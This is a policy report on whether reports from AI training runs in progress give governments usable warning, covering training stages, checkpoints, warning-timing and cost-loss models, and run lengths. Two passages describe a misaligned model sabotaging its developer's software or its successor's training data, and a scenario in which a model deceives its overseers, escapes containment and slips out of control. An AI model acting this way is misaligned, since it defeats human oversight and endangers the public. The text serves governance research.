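# Whether Watching AI Training Runs in Progress Gives Governments Usable Warning

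## How a frontier model is made and when a government could look

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a few companies can afford to build one, and governments and other outsiders have mostly learned what a new model can do once it was finished or nearly finished. Since 2023, various researchers have proposed that developers report to a government while they are still training a model. The idea is that officials who learn of a dangerous capability during training would have some time to prepare for it or intervene.

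In these proposals, a "dangerous" model is one that could cause, or greatly help someone cause, large-scale harm unless strong safeguards hold. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) considers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. How soon anyone could spot such a model depends on the steps developers take to build it and the order of those steps.

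### From plan to release

Work on a frontier model begins well before the main computation. The developer collects and cleans training data and runs many smaller experiments to find out which training recipe is worth the money. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on the reason: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing." By the time the company commits to the large spending, it has budgeted its compute and arranged for its chips, and it usually has some forecast of the results.

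Pre-training comes next, and is what people usually mean by a training run. It is a continuous computation that produces the model's weights. A model is a network of simple processing units, and the weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. The developer feeds the network a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, the process takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language, code and science but only continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant.

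Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The developer may train the model further on examples of good answers. The developer also uses reinforcement learning, in which the training procedure rewards high-scoring outputs and penalises low-scoring ones. The scores can reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers now also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes more of the recent gains to this training and to letting models work longer on a problem, after a decade in which progress came largely from bigger training runs.

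Developers test models at several stages. They alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, and many also test earlier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an independent evaluator's comparison of leading companies' safety policies, found that the policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to establish the most a model can do, so testers work on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools or extra training that bring an ability out. Safeguards can hide abilities, since testers learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of that model, therefore includes analyses of a "helpful only" version with no safeguards.

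Before release, the company's own staff usually start using the model. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it published the system card. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes companies using such models for AI research, where they write code, generate training data and help evaluate other models. With that access, a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, or that an intruder has tampered with, could plant weaknesses in the company's software or poison its successor's training data. Outsiders see very little of this stage. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that internal use before release blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it.

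Many companies release a model through an app or a programming interface and keep the weights private, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive cybersecurity work. Development continues after release, as companies fine-tune the model and connect it to new tools, and users find better ways to prompt it. None of this requires repeating the pre-training.

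### Training compute and checkpoints

Reporting on a training run in progress is practical because the developer can measure the computation and copy the model while training continues.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a single run, it equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip actually performs per second, times the running time. Since the developer plans the total in advance, the compute used so far shows how far along the run is. A run planned at 10²⁶ operations is 40 per cent complete when it has used 4 × 10²⁵, though the model may not have 40 per cent of its eventual abilities at that point.

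*Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, and attributes the growth to more chips, better chips and longer training. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ operations as a level that perhaps no model had yet reached. The largest known run in Epoch AI's overview of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about five times as many. Many developers do not publish the figure, so newer models may well exceed it.

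A checkpoint, which some developers call a "snapshot", is a copy of the model's weights saved part-way through training. Developers save checkpoints mainly to protect against breakdowns. Thousands of chips work in lockstep, so one faulty processor can halt the whole job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report from the AI infrastructure company Lablup, cites Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions during the 54 days of pre-training its Llama 3 405B model, about one every three hours. It also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure roughly every half hour. After a failure, the developer restarts from the latest checkpoint, and the chips redo any work done since it was saved. Lablup itself recorded 406 bursts of checkpoint saving, about seven a day, over 55 days of training a 102-billion-parameter model on about 500 chips.

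To restart training cleanly, a developer has to save the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the seeds of the random-number generators as well as the weights, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of large training jobs. A tester who only wants to know what the model can do needs only the weights and the software to run them.

Researchers also use checkpoints to track how a model learns during training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 checkpoints of OLMo 3, an openly published model. Half of them came from the first stage of training, between step 0 and step 1,413,814. Each step is one adjustment of the model's weights.

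Such testing need not interrupt the run. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small example, a Tamil-language model trained for 147.7 hours on one machine with eight chips. During the run, the developers copied checkpoints off the machine, which took 30 to 70 minutes each, and evaluated some of them elsewhere. They also confirmed that a converted copy gave almost exactly the same outputs as the original, which any outside tester would want to check. For much of the run, though, they copied only the checkpoints, so the logs and validation records existed only on the training machine. An official who received only a checkpoint would lack the same records. A frontier checkpoint is far larger, and testing it for dangerous capabilities takes much more than a routine benchmark, so the Tamil project is evidence for little beyond the mechanics of copying and testing checkpoints during a run.

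### Three points at which a government could receive information

A planned-run notice reaches the government before training begins and would give details such as the run's dates, its intended compute and the capabilities the developer expects. A mid-run report arrives during training and would give the compute used so far and the results of tests on checkpoints. Pre-deployment testing is done on the finished or nearly finished model before release, and would show officials, or testers working for them, what the model can do.

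The case for requiring notice of planned training runs is fairly well developed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies start by notifying the government of planned frontier runs. As risks rise, regulators could require a risk assessment before each run, including details of information security and testing plans. Eventually, they might have to approve particular runs, much as they now approve rocket launches. Testing before deployment already happens. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, for tests in areas including cyberattack and loss of control. The idea of looking during training took shape in a few publications in 2023.

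### Where the idea of looking mid-run came from

Shevlane and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, set out a sequence of steps for developers. Before a frontier run, the developer would test weaker models, including experimental versions built while developing the new model, and try to forecast what the planned run would produce. During the run, researchers could test for extreme risks at regular intervals. If the results were worrying enough, the company should delay a scheduled run or pause one in progress. It could then study why a dangerous capability had appeared, change the training method, or settle for a smaller model.

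Shevlane and colleagues recognized that pausing a training run would be commercially awkward. In a footnote, they advise companies to have other projects ready for the idle chips and to avoid firm promises to customers and investors about release dates. In this scheme, the developer does much of the testing and decides whether to pause. Governments mainly receive the results, although Shevlane and colleagues allow that in a mature system a regulator might have to approve a risky run.

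Writing about regulation, Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess models for dangerous capabilities during training as well as immediately after it. They explained in a footnote that training can take several months and that companies commonly copy a model along the way to see how training is progressing, so it "may be sensible" to require assessments part-way through. They worried that a dangerous capability could emerge mid-run and then spread or grow stronger. Thieves can steal a model's weights while it is still in development.

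The proposal closest to a mid-run report to government came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The UK government had just obtained pledges of early access to models from three leading companies, but Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, doubted that access alone would give it enough foresight. Companies were publishing less at the time, and OpenAI had declined to disclose the compute behind GPT-4. The paper suggested a voluntary "training run report" covering capability evaluations and compute, including the number, type and location of the chips. Developers would submit increasingly full versions before training, periodically during it, and before and after deployment. Ideally the government would be told at least a month before training and again a month before deployment.

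Mulani and Whittlestone argued that access to the finished model was no substitute for these reports. The reports would include results of tests that the government could not run itself and facts that nobody can learn by using a model, and some of this information would arrive before training was over. They proposed a staff of three (a policy manager and two technical experts) to handle the reports. They also warned that a company may run fewer revealing tests if it must hand over the results, a problem that any such scheme has to deal with. They wanted better preparation through technical standards, guidance to regulators and security planning. This is a more modest aim than pausing a run, and a government could act more slowly and still achieve it.

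Parts of the idea have since entered official documents and company pledges. In a paper on safety processes for frontier AI, the UK government describes evaluations as a basis for decisions about training models as well as deploying them, and asks companies to be ready to pause development if the necessary safeguards are missing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists information governments might receive about current and upcoming runs, including the model's architecture, data, compute and training objectives. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, sixteen companies pledged to assess risks "before and during training", as appropriate, and to share details they could not publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Under this wording, a company can keep its promise to assess risks during training without telling a government anything until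 the run is over. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses this gap.

Information from the middle of a training run may come too late or reveal too little for a government to act on. A run lasts weeks or months, and in the time remaining officials would have to understand the report, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. The danger may also not exist yet. Post-training, new tools and longer thinking can give a model abilities that did not appear in its checkpoints, so an accurate mid-run report could describe a harmless model that later becomes dangerous.

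## What makes a warning usable

Whether a warning is usable depends on what a government wants to do with it. A report that reaches officials three weeks before a model's release leaves time to ask the company for more tests, but far too little to pass a law. To be usable, a warning must arrive early enough for the intended action to take effect, show that danger is probable enough to justify the action, and reach a government that has the power to act.

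### Timing

Suppose that a developer tests a checkpoint and finds something worrying. Four delays follow. The developer checks the result and sends it to the government (reporting). Officials work out what it means (interpretation). Somebody with authority chooses what to do (decision). Then the action needs time to work (taking effect): a company cannot comply with an order instantly, and software firms need a while to patch the weaknesses that a new model could exploit. The deadline is the moment by which the action must take effect to prevent the harm. It varies with the harm, since a thief could take the weights months before the public can use the model. The warning is in time if

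time from finding to deadline > reporting + interpretation + decision + taking effect.

The government doesn't learn of a signal until the reporting delay is over, so its lead time starts then. For the warning to be usable, that lead time must exceed the response time, which is the sum of the other three delays. A developer that holds back a result for two weeks uses up as much time as an agency that spends two weeks looking for the right expert.

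Intelligence services have long worked with much the same condition. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) draws seven principles of warning from the intelligence literature and from practitioners. One is that decision-makers need time both to make a decision and to enact it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a mathematical model of an analyst's choices in which each possible response has its own minimum lead time. In the model, an alert that comes too late to allow that lead time counts as a failure, just as giving no alert does.

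### Reliability and the value of a signal

Weather forecasters have a simple way of deciding when a warning justifies a precaution. *Predictability and economic value* traces it to the early twentieth century and gives the example of ice on the road. The decision-maker can pay a cost C for protection, or do nothing and suffer a loss L if ice forms. If the probability of ice is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so protection is worth buying when pL exceeds C, which is the same as p exceeding C/L. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability is above 10 per cent.

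For a training run, L is the loss that the government's action avoids if the model is dangerous, which may be only part of the total harm. A signal matters because it changes the probability of danger to a new value, r (the posterior probability). The signal meets the reliability condition if r × L exceeds C.

The value of a signal follows from this. Suppose that the government would otherwise do nothing. With probability P(signal), the signal arrives. If r × L is greater than C, the government now acts and is better off on average by r × L − C. If it is smaller, the government goes on doing nothing and gains nothing. Nor does anything change if the signal never comes. On average, therefore,

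value = P(signal) × (r × L − C), or zero if acting is not worthwhile.

Suppose, for illustration, that one frontier run in twenty produces a dangerous model, and that a mid-run test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous runs and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The test then flags 13.5 per cent of all runs, and 29.6 per cent of those are dangerous. If pausing a run costs 20 units and avoids a loss of 100 when the model is dangerous, the test is worth 0.135 × (29.6 − 20), or about 1.3 units per run, before subtracting the cost of testing.

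The formula holds only if the government would not act without the signal. That is true in the example, since the expected loss from an average run is 5 units and a pause costs 20. Where pL is greater than C, the government should act on every run, and a signal helps only if its absence lets officials do less. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) allows for both cases by comparing forecasts with either always taking precautions or never taking them, whichever has the lower expected cost. Nobody can put a firm figure on r or L for a frontier model, so the formula is better for identifying worthless signals than for measuring the value of good ones.

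### Power to act

Even a prompt and convincing warning is useless if nobody can act on it. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a study of warnings about abrupt climate change, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) stress that a warning system needs a decision-maker who can prevent the event or limit the damage. Governments mostly have to use powers they already hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that major legislation typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month.

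A government that cannot order a company to pause can still ask it to, and the company may agree. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds a compliance rate, the probability that action follows a warning, to the weather forecaster's calculation. In the formula above, this rate multiplies the signal's value, so the signal is worth half as much if companies honour half of the government's requests.

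Governments can also lose the power to act. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes many chips, but running it takes only a few. Stopping its training means controlling a small number of very large sites. Once the weights exist, anyone with a copy can use them on modest hardware, and no government can easily prove to another that every copy is gone. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is writing about an international halt to catastrophically dangerous models, which is far more demanding than most government actions. But a warning is still more useful during training, when the model is easier to control, as long as nobody has already stolen a capable checkpoint.

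### Three signals that fall short

Suppose an accurate test result reaches officials one day before the deadline. They can be almost certain of the danger, but if their planned action takes a week, it avoids no loss, so L is zero and the signal is worth nothing for that purpose. It might still prompt a phone call asking the company to postpone the release. Governments that wait for certainty are likely to be in this position often. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, places unambiguous warning of a war in the final days before it starts, when the enemy is making its last preparations.

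Officials might learn, months ahead, that a run will use more compute than any before it. If that is true of every frontier run, dangerous or harmless, it doesn't change the probability that this one is dangerous. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of danger by how many times more likely the signal is from a dangerous run than from a harmless one, and here that ratio is 1. The government gains no new reason to pause the run, but it does learn when to have its testers ready.

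In the last case, a test that officials trust shows two months ahead that a model will be able to break into hospital networks, but no law lets them delay the run. The warning is timely and reliable, but officials can't use it to stop the model unless the company agrees. They could still spend the two months helping hospitals patch their systems.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures. The article examines warnings before the COVID-19 pandemic in the UK, Russian interference in the 2016 US election and the annexation of Crimea, and judges each on the quality of the analysis, how well the warning was communicated and how receptive leaders were. Performance often varied widely across the three criteria. This is a fair criticism of any yes-or-no definition, and the hospital case shows why a warning's usability has to be judged separately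 for each action. Receptiveness matters as well as legal power, because a government may be able to act but not want to.

### Notice, transparency and blame

Much reporting about AI serves purposes other than warning. A notice that a training run has started is only information until someone connects it to a decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a test before they build it. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) held that no warning exists until a policymaker has received it and knows it is a warning. On that view, a report sent to an agency during a training run is not a warning while it remains unread.

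Public transparency involves more people and usually works more slowly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports it because it lets journalists, researchers and civil society join governments in holding companies to account, and recommends a concrete plan for using what companies disclose. Without such a plan, disclosure may achieve little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes an argument that transparency rules can be feasible and cheap to adopt and still give consumers no protection they can act on.

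Other records exist so that a court or regulator can establish afterwards who was at fault. They need to be complete and hard to falsify, but it may matter little whether they arrive this month or next year. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, mostly don't require an incident to be reported until harm has occurred. They read SB 53 as covering the theft of a model's weights only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. The prospect of blame may make companies more careful, but a report made at that point comes too late to prevent that particular harm. Gomez and colleagues would escalate earlier when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

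### Detection, escalation and response

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides the US government's handling of a warning into three stages. Detection means officials receive information about a threat. Escalation means they recognise it as a threat and pass it to senior officials. Response means the government intervenes in time and with some effect. The reporting delay is part of detection, most of the interpretation is part of escalation, and the decision and the time it needs to take effect are part of response.

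In one scenario, a company develops a model that speeds up AI research. Its previous model made research two or three times as fast, and preliminary estimates put the new one at ten times. Evaluations suggest the new model will soon be able to deceive the people overseeing it and break out of the software that contains it. The safety team asks to slow down, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear a less careful rival will get there first. Within a few days to a few months, the model far surpasses the best human scientists, and the company loses control of it.

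In this story the company's own researchers notice first, so detection depends on the government hearing from them. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers, and a hotline with staff who can recognise an AI emergency. They also note that under the US reporting rules of the time, a developer that came across a worrying ability in mid-development, outside a formal safety test, did not have to tell the government.

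Escalation can fail because a junior official does not know whom to tell, or because a senior one does not see why skill at AI research matters to national security. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a clearinghouse that would receive reports of such capabilities and pass them to agencies already assigned to deal with them, giving those agencies as much time as possible to respond.

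In an invented scenario, Wasil and colleagues set the government a target of 48 hours to halt the model's development, secure its weights and convene experts. Real governments may need much longer, and the target assumes that the government has the power to halt a private company's work.

### When tests lag behind the model

So far this section has counted time from a finding, but tests can produce the finding late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on one scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and assume that AI systems climb it over time. Testers run tests aimed at various levels and estimate a system's level as the highest it demonstrably reaches. In this model, tests can miss an ability but never give a false positive, so the estimate is a lower bound.

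Let k be the sensitivity of the tests, the rate at which they detect danger per unit of the scale. If k is constant and a system's true level is y, the probability that the tests detect nothing above level x is exp(−k(y − x)). Once the system is well up the scale, the estimate is too low by about 1/k on average, and this error is the bias. When a system has passed a danger threshold by a distance d, the probability that nobody has noticed is still exp(−kd). The lag is the time between crossing the threshold and detecting it.

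Bova and colleagues model danger that rises by one unit per time step and set the threshold at 5. Their better set of tests detects the crossing after half a step on average. A set with a quarter of the sensitivity takes 1.5 steps and has a just under 10 per cent chance of never detecting it. If sensitivity collapses above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests, the weaker set misses the crossing 40 per cent of the time and the better set about 10 per cent. If the threshold itself lies beyond the point where sensitivity collapses, each set has a more than 80 per cent chance of missing the crossing.

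More sensitive tests around the level that current systems have reached reduce the bias, and sensitive tests at and just above the threshold reduce the lag. If the whole budget goes to tests at the current frontier, systems overtake them, and if it all goes to tests at a distant threshold, officials can't see systems approaching it and have little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between the two and starting early, since a late start requires more investment in less time.

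They also warn that infrequent sampling can lead to sudden jumps in the underestimate. This supports mid-run tests, which add observations between one finished model and the next, although running an insensitive test more often doesn't make it more sensitive. The model's numbers are purely illustrative, and it assumes there are no false positives, so it covers only half of the reliability problem.

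### False alarms and cheaper actions

A needless pause is expensive for the developer and may also weaken the response to other threats. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* emphasises that leaders who devote scarce attention and resources to a threat that never materialises may neglect one that does. Du Plessis and colleagues add that false alarms damage a warning system's credibility. That would lower what Roulston and Smith call the compliance rate for the next warning.

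Even a sensible threshold will produce some false alarms. Of the cases that only just reach a 10 per cent threshold, nine in ten will be harmless. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) describes a method that triggers warnings while the risk is still fairly low, because a bridge collapse typically costs far more than the traffic disruption from a closure.

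Waiting for better evidence uses up lead time. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat this as a repeated choice between alerting now and waiting for another signal, and apply it to the attack on Pearl Harbor. They conclude that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. Silence from an AI developer could also be informative, but only if officials were expecting a report on a fixed date.

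A government can avoid part of the dilemma by choosing a less burdensome action. Suppose the test in the earlier example gets worse and flags 30 per cent of harmless runs. Only about 12 per cent of flagged runs are then dangerous, too few to justify a pause. But officials might be able to strengthen defences instead, accepting a loss of 2 units to avoid a loss of 25 if the model is dangerous.

| | Pause the run | Strengthen defences |
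|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | 20 | 2 |
| Loss avoided if the model is dangerous | 100 | 25 |
| Probability of danger needed | 20% | 8% |
| Value per run with the better test | 1.3 | 0.73 |
| Value per run with the worse test | 0 | 0.35 |

With the worse test, the signal gives no reason to pause but still gives some reason to prepare. The certainty an action needs depends on the ratio of its cost to the loss it avoids, so an action that is low-cost because it does very little may need as much certainty as a pause. If strengthening defences cost less than 1.25 units, it would be worth doing for every run, and the mid-run report would add nothing to the case for it. Du Plessis and colleagues similarly observe that an action that costs nothing and can only help should be taken without waiting for a warning.

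### Preparing without a prediction

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments should rely on prediction. Officials usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the highest-ranked ones. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. AI is even harder to predict, because experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when its capabilities will arrive.

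One proposal is to start from the capabilities a government needs, such as being able to contain a model that is already in use. Its scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber threats, and were chosen for variety, regardless of likelihood. Raters then judge whether each capability is relevant to a scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help, and what side effects it would have.

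In a pilot covering 13 of 65 capabilities, all but one needed preparation. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every decision rule the team tried, which suggests that a government could start with these two before deciding how much risk it will tolerate. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. The team supplied the ratings itself, with at most two per capability, and considers the ranking tentative.

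This kind of preparation shortens the response time, so a signal that would have come too late for an unprepared government can become usable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes a related case for emergency plans, since legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. More information helps little when the ability to respond is what's lacking. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company whose evaluations produced findings every two weeks for five months, during which it changed its live system three times. This suggests that the company was slower to fix problems than to find them, although it may instead have bundled many fixes into each release. Monthly checkpoint reports could similarly pile up at an agency with nobody free to act on them.

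Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not specify triggers. It identifies what a government should be able to do, but not when to pay for measures too expensive to keep ready all the time. A mid-run report could trigger such a measure if officials can complete the measure before the deadline.

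## How long training runs last and how fast capability rises within them

How much time a mid-run report can give a government depends on how long the run lasts and when in the run the model becomes dangerous. Researchers have published a fair amount about run length but much less about when dangerous abilities appear, so this section uses a worked example to illustrate the timing.

### Run lengths at the frontier

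Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. It fitted an exponential trend, by publication date, to the 38 language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out and for which it had an estimate of training time. Among notable AI models of every kind, it finds slower growth, by a factor of about 1.2 a year since 2010.

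The figures for individual models look less like a steady climb:

| Model | Developer | Published | Training time (days) | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
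| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| EXAONE 4.0 | LG AI Research | July 2025 | 133 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |

Training time rose from two weeks for GPT-3 to three months for GPT-4 and has since stayed about the same. Llama's run took 89 days, though Meta counted interruptions over only 54 of them. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so the increase must have come from more and faster chips. If the 1.4-fold trend had continued smoothly, a frontier run would have taken about four months in early 2025 and would take more than seven now.

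A long run can also mean that the developer has few chips. The longest language-model run listed by Epoch AI, for the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-180B, took 180 days and used a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. EXAONE 4.0 trained for six weeks longer than Grok 3 on less than a hundredth of the compute. Governments may therefore have less time to respond during runs by the best-equipped developers, whose models would worry them most.

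Recent figures are scarce. The list includes only two language models from 2025, Grok 3 and EXAONE 4.0, and none from 2026. Outsiders mostly get occasional announcements that a run has finished or is about to. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, relays two from Elon Musk. In May 2026 he said that xAI's base model with 1.5 trillion parameters (the number of weights) had finished training and moved on to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In July he said that a successor with 2 trillion would finish its initial training the following week. Without start dates, outsiders cannot work out how long either run took. But an agency receiving mid-run reports from xAI could easily have started getting reports on the second model before it had finished reviewing those on the first.

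### Why waiting limits run length

Developers could in principle train for years. The usual argument that they won't comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Imagine a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best model possible by a deadline T and has to choose a date S to buy chips and start. The compute each dollar buys is

H(S) × (T − S),

where H(S) is the performance per dollar of the chips on sale at the start. If the developer waits, H rises because chips get better, but less time is left to use them. With H growing at a rate g, the gain and the loss balance when T − S = 1/g. Anyone who trains for longer than that will lose to a rival who started later on better chips.

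Sevilla and colleagues put the growth rate g for hardware at 0.281 a year, which gives a longest sensible run of about 3.6 years. Algorithms improve too, and a developer more or less fixes the training recipe at the start of a run, which is another reason to delay starting. Adding their figure for algorithms, 0.541, lowers the limit to 1.2 years. If budgets are also growing and the developer can't add chips mid-run, the limit falls to 6.5 months.

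Epoch AI's newer estimate puts the limit on the length of a training run at 8.6 months. It assumes faster algorithmic progress than the older estimate, at 3 times a year, and that hardware price-performance improves 1.35 times a year. The growth rates are the natural logarithms of these figures, 1.10 and 0.30, and dividing 1 by their sum gives 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. The confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, partly because algorithmic progress could be anywhere between 2 and 6 times a year. The calculation leaves out growing budgets because developers can now, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run in progress and needn't wait for next year's money to start. If training times keep growing at 1.4 times a year, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

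The model poorly describes how developers actually decide. In a sample of 95 past runs, the chips were on average about two and a half years out of date. If developers were trading run length against chip quality, longer runs ought to have used less cost-effective chips than shorter runs in the same year, but in almost every year there was no such relationship. This isn't very surprising, because new generations of chips arrive every year or two, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually ends up buying the same chip. Developers also keep their chips after a run, while the model in effect assumes they throw them away. When deciding when to stop, they probably think more about how much the AI system is still improving and how much attention and market share they would lose by releasing it late.

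The limit has held up better than the reasoning behind it. The longest run in that sample lasted six months, which is within most versions of the limit. It seems safe to assume that a government relying on mid-run reporting will rarely have a year to watch a model in training, and about three months is a reasonable guess for the largest runs. Epoch AI points out that even if runs stop getting longer, developers could keep scaling by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several of them. Training compute would then keep rising without giving officials any extra time.

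### Stages that last days

The biggest AI companies don't publish timelines of their training stages, but the Allen Institute for AI has published one for its open model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning version. Pre-training took 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, including the time lost to crashes. The model then went through a day and a half of "midtraining" on a smaller set of high-quality text and problems in mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by a day of training on long documents.

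Post-training for Olmo 3 took about nine days. Fine-tuning on worked examples took two days, a quarter of which went to evaluating and merging the results. Training on preferences needed only 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster kept failing. Reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of which was lost to instability. After releasing the model, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the improved result as Olmo 3.1. This extension lasted more than twice as long as all the original post-training.

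*EngGPT2* (2026), the report on another model far below frontier scale, reports similar proportions. Pre-training took about 23 days, long-document training 20 hours, midtraining seven days and post-training about ten days. Post-training took roughly a quarter of the time but less than 2 per cent of the chip-hours, so a regulator who tracked only total compute would hardly have noticed it.

Capability can rise quickly in these short stages. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by taking its own pre-trained model and training it further with only reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers in the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The training took about 198 hours on 512 chips, or just over eight days, so the score rose by an average of more than seven percentage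 points a day. DeepSeek then trained the more polished R1 in about 80 hours.

A government that received monthly checkpoint results could miss a stage like this. Even with daily checkpoints, if reports took a week to arrive, officials would get the first day's results as the last day began. Such stages are one reason for the objection that danger arises after pre-training. But they may get longer. The extra 21 days for Olmo 3.1 suggest that developers will keep training while the model is still improving, and frontier companies have far more chips for this.

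### A 100-day run

Suppose a run lasts 100 days at a constant rate of compute, and the model's capability rises by the same amount each time the compute used so far doubles (that is, with the logarithm of compute). Real capabilities rise less regularly, but this assumption makes the timing easy to follow.

On day 50 the model has used half its compute, so it is one doubling short of its final total. Its capability rises as much between day 25 and day 50 as in the second half of the run. Suppose the model becomes dangerous half a doubling short of its final total. It reaches that point on day 71, after using 1/√2, or 71 per cent, of its compute. If the harm is theft of the weights, the deadline is also day 71, because a thief could use the weights as soon as they are dangerous.

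The developer tests the day-60 checkpoint, and the results reach the government on day 67, four days before the deadline. A week is fairly quick for a serious test. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's testers measure how long a task a model can complete. They get access to the model, try out different tools on a small set of tasks, launch about a thousand runs on a larger set, restart the ones that break, and check whether the model cheated. The thousand runs should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. If it took two weeks, the day-60 results would arrive on day 74, three days after the deadline.

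The day-60 report also describes a checkpoint that is still below the threshold, so an official who reads it as an account of what the model can do will see nothing dangerous. It becomes a warning only if someone extends the curve to day 71, and someone willing to do that can do it much earlier. A correct forecast that reaches the government on day 30 gives 41 days of warning, about ten times as much as the day-60 report allows. Most of the lead time comes from extrapolating early results, and close testing near the threshold adds very little.

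Some officials may reject an extrapolation and want a test showing that the model has already crossed a danger threshold. They will always be too late to prevent the theft of a newly dangerous checkpoint, but they may still have time to prevent later harms, such as misuse after release. The table gives the timing for different thresholds, assuming that the developer tests a checkpoint on the day the model crosses the threshold and takes a week to report the result.

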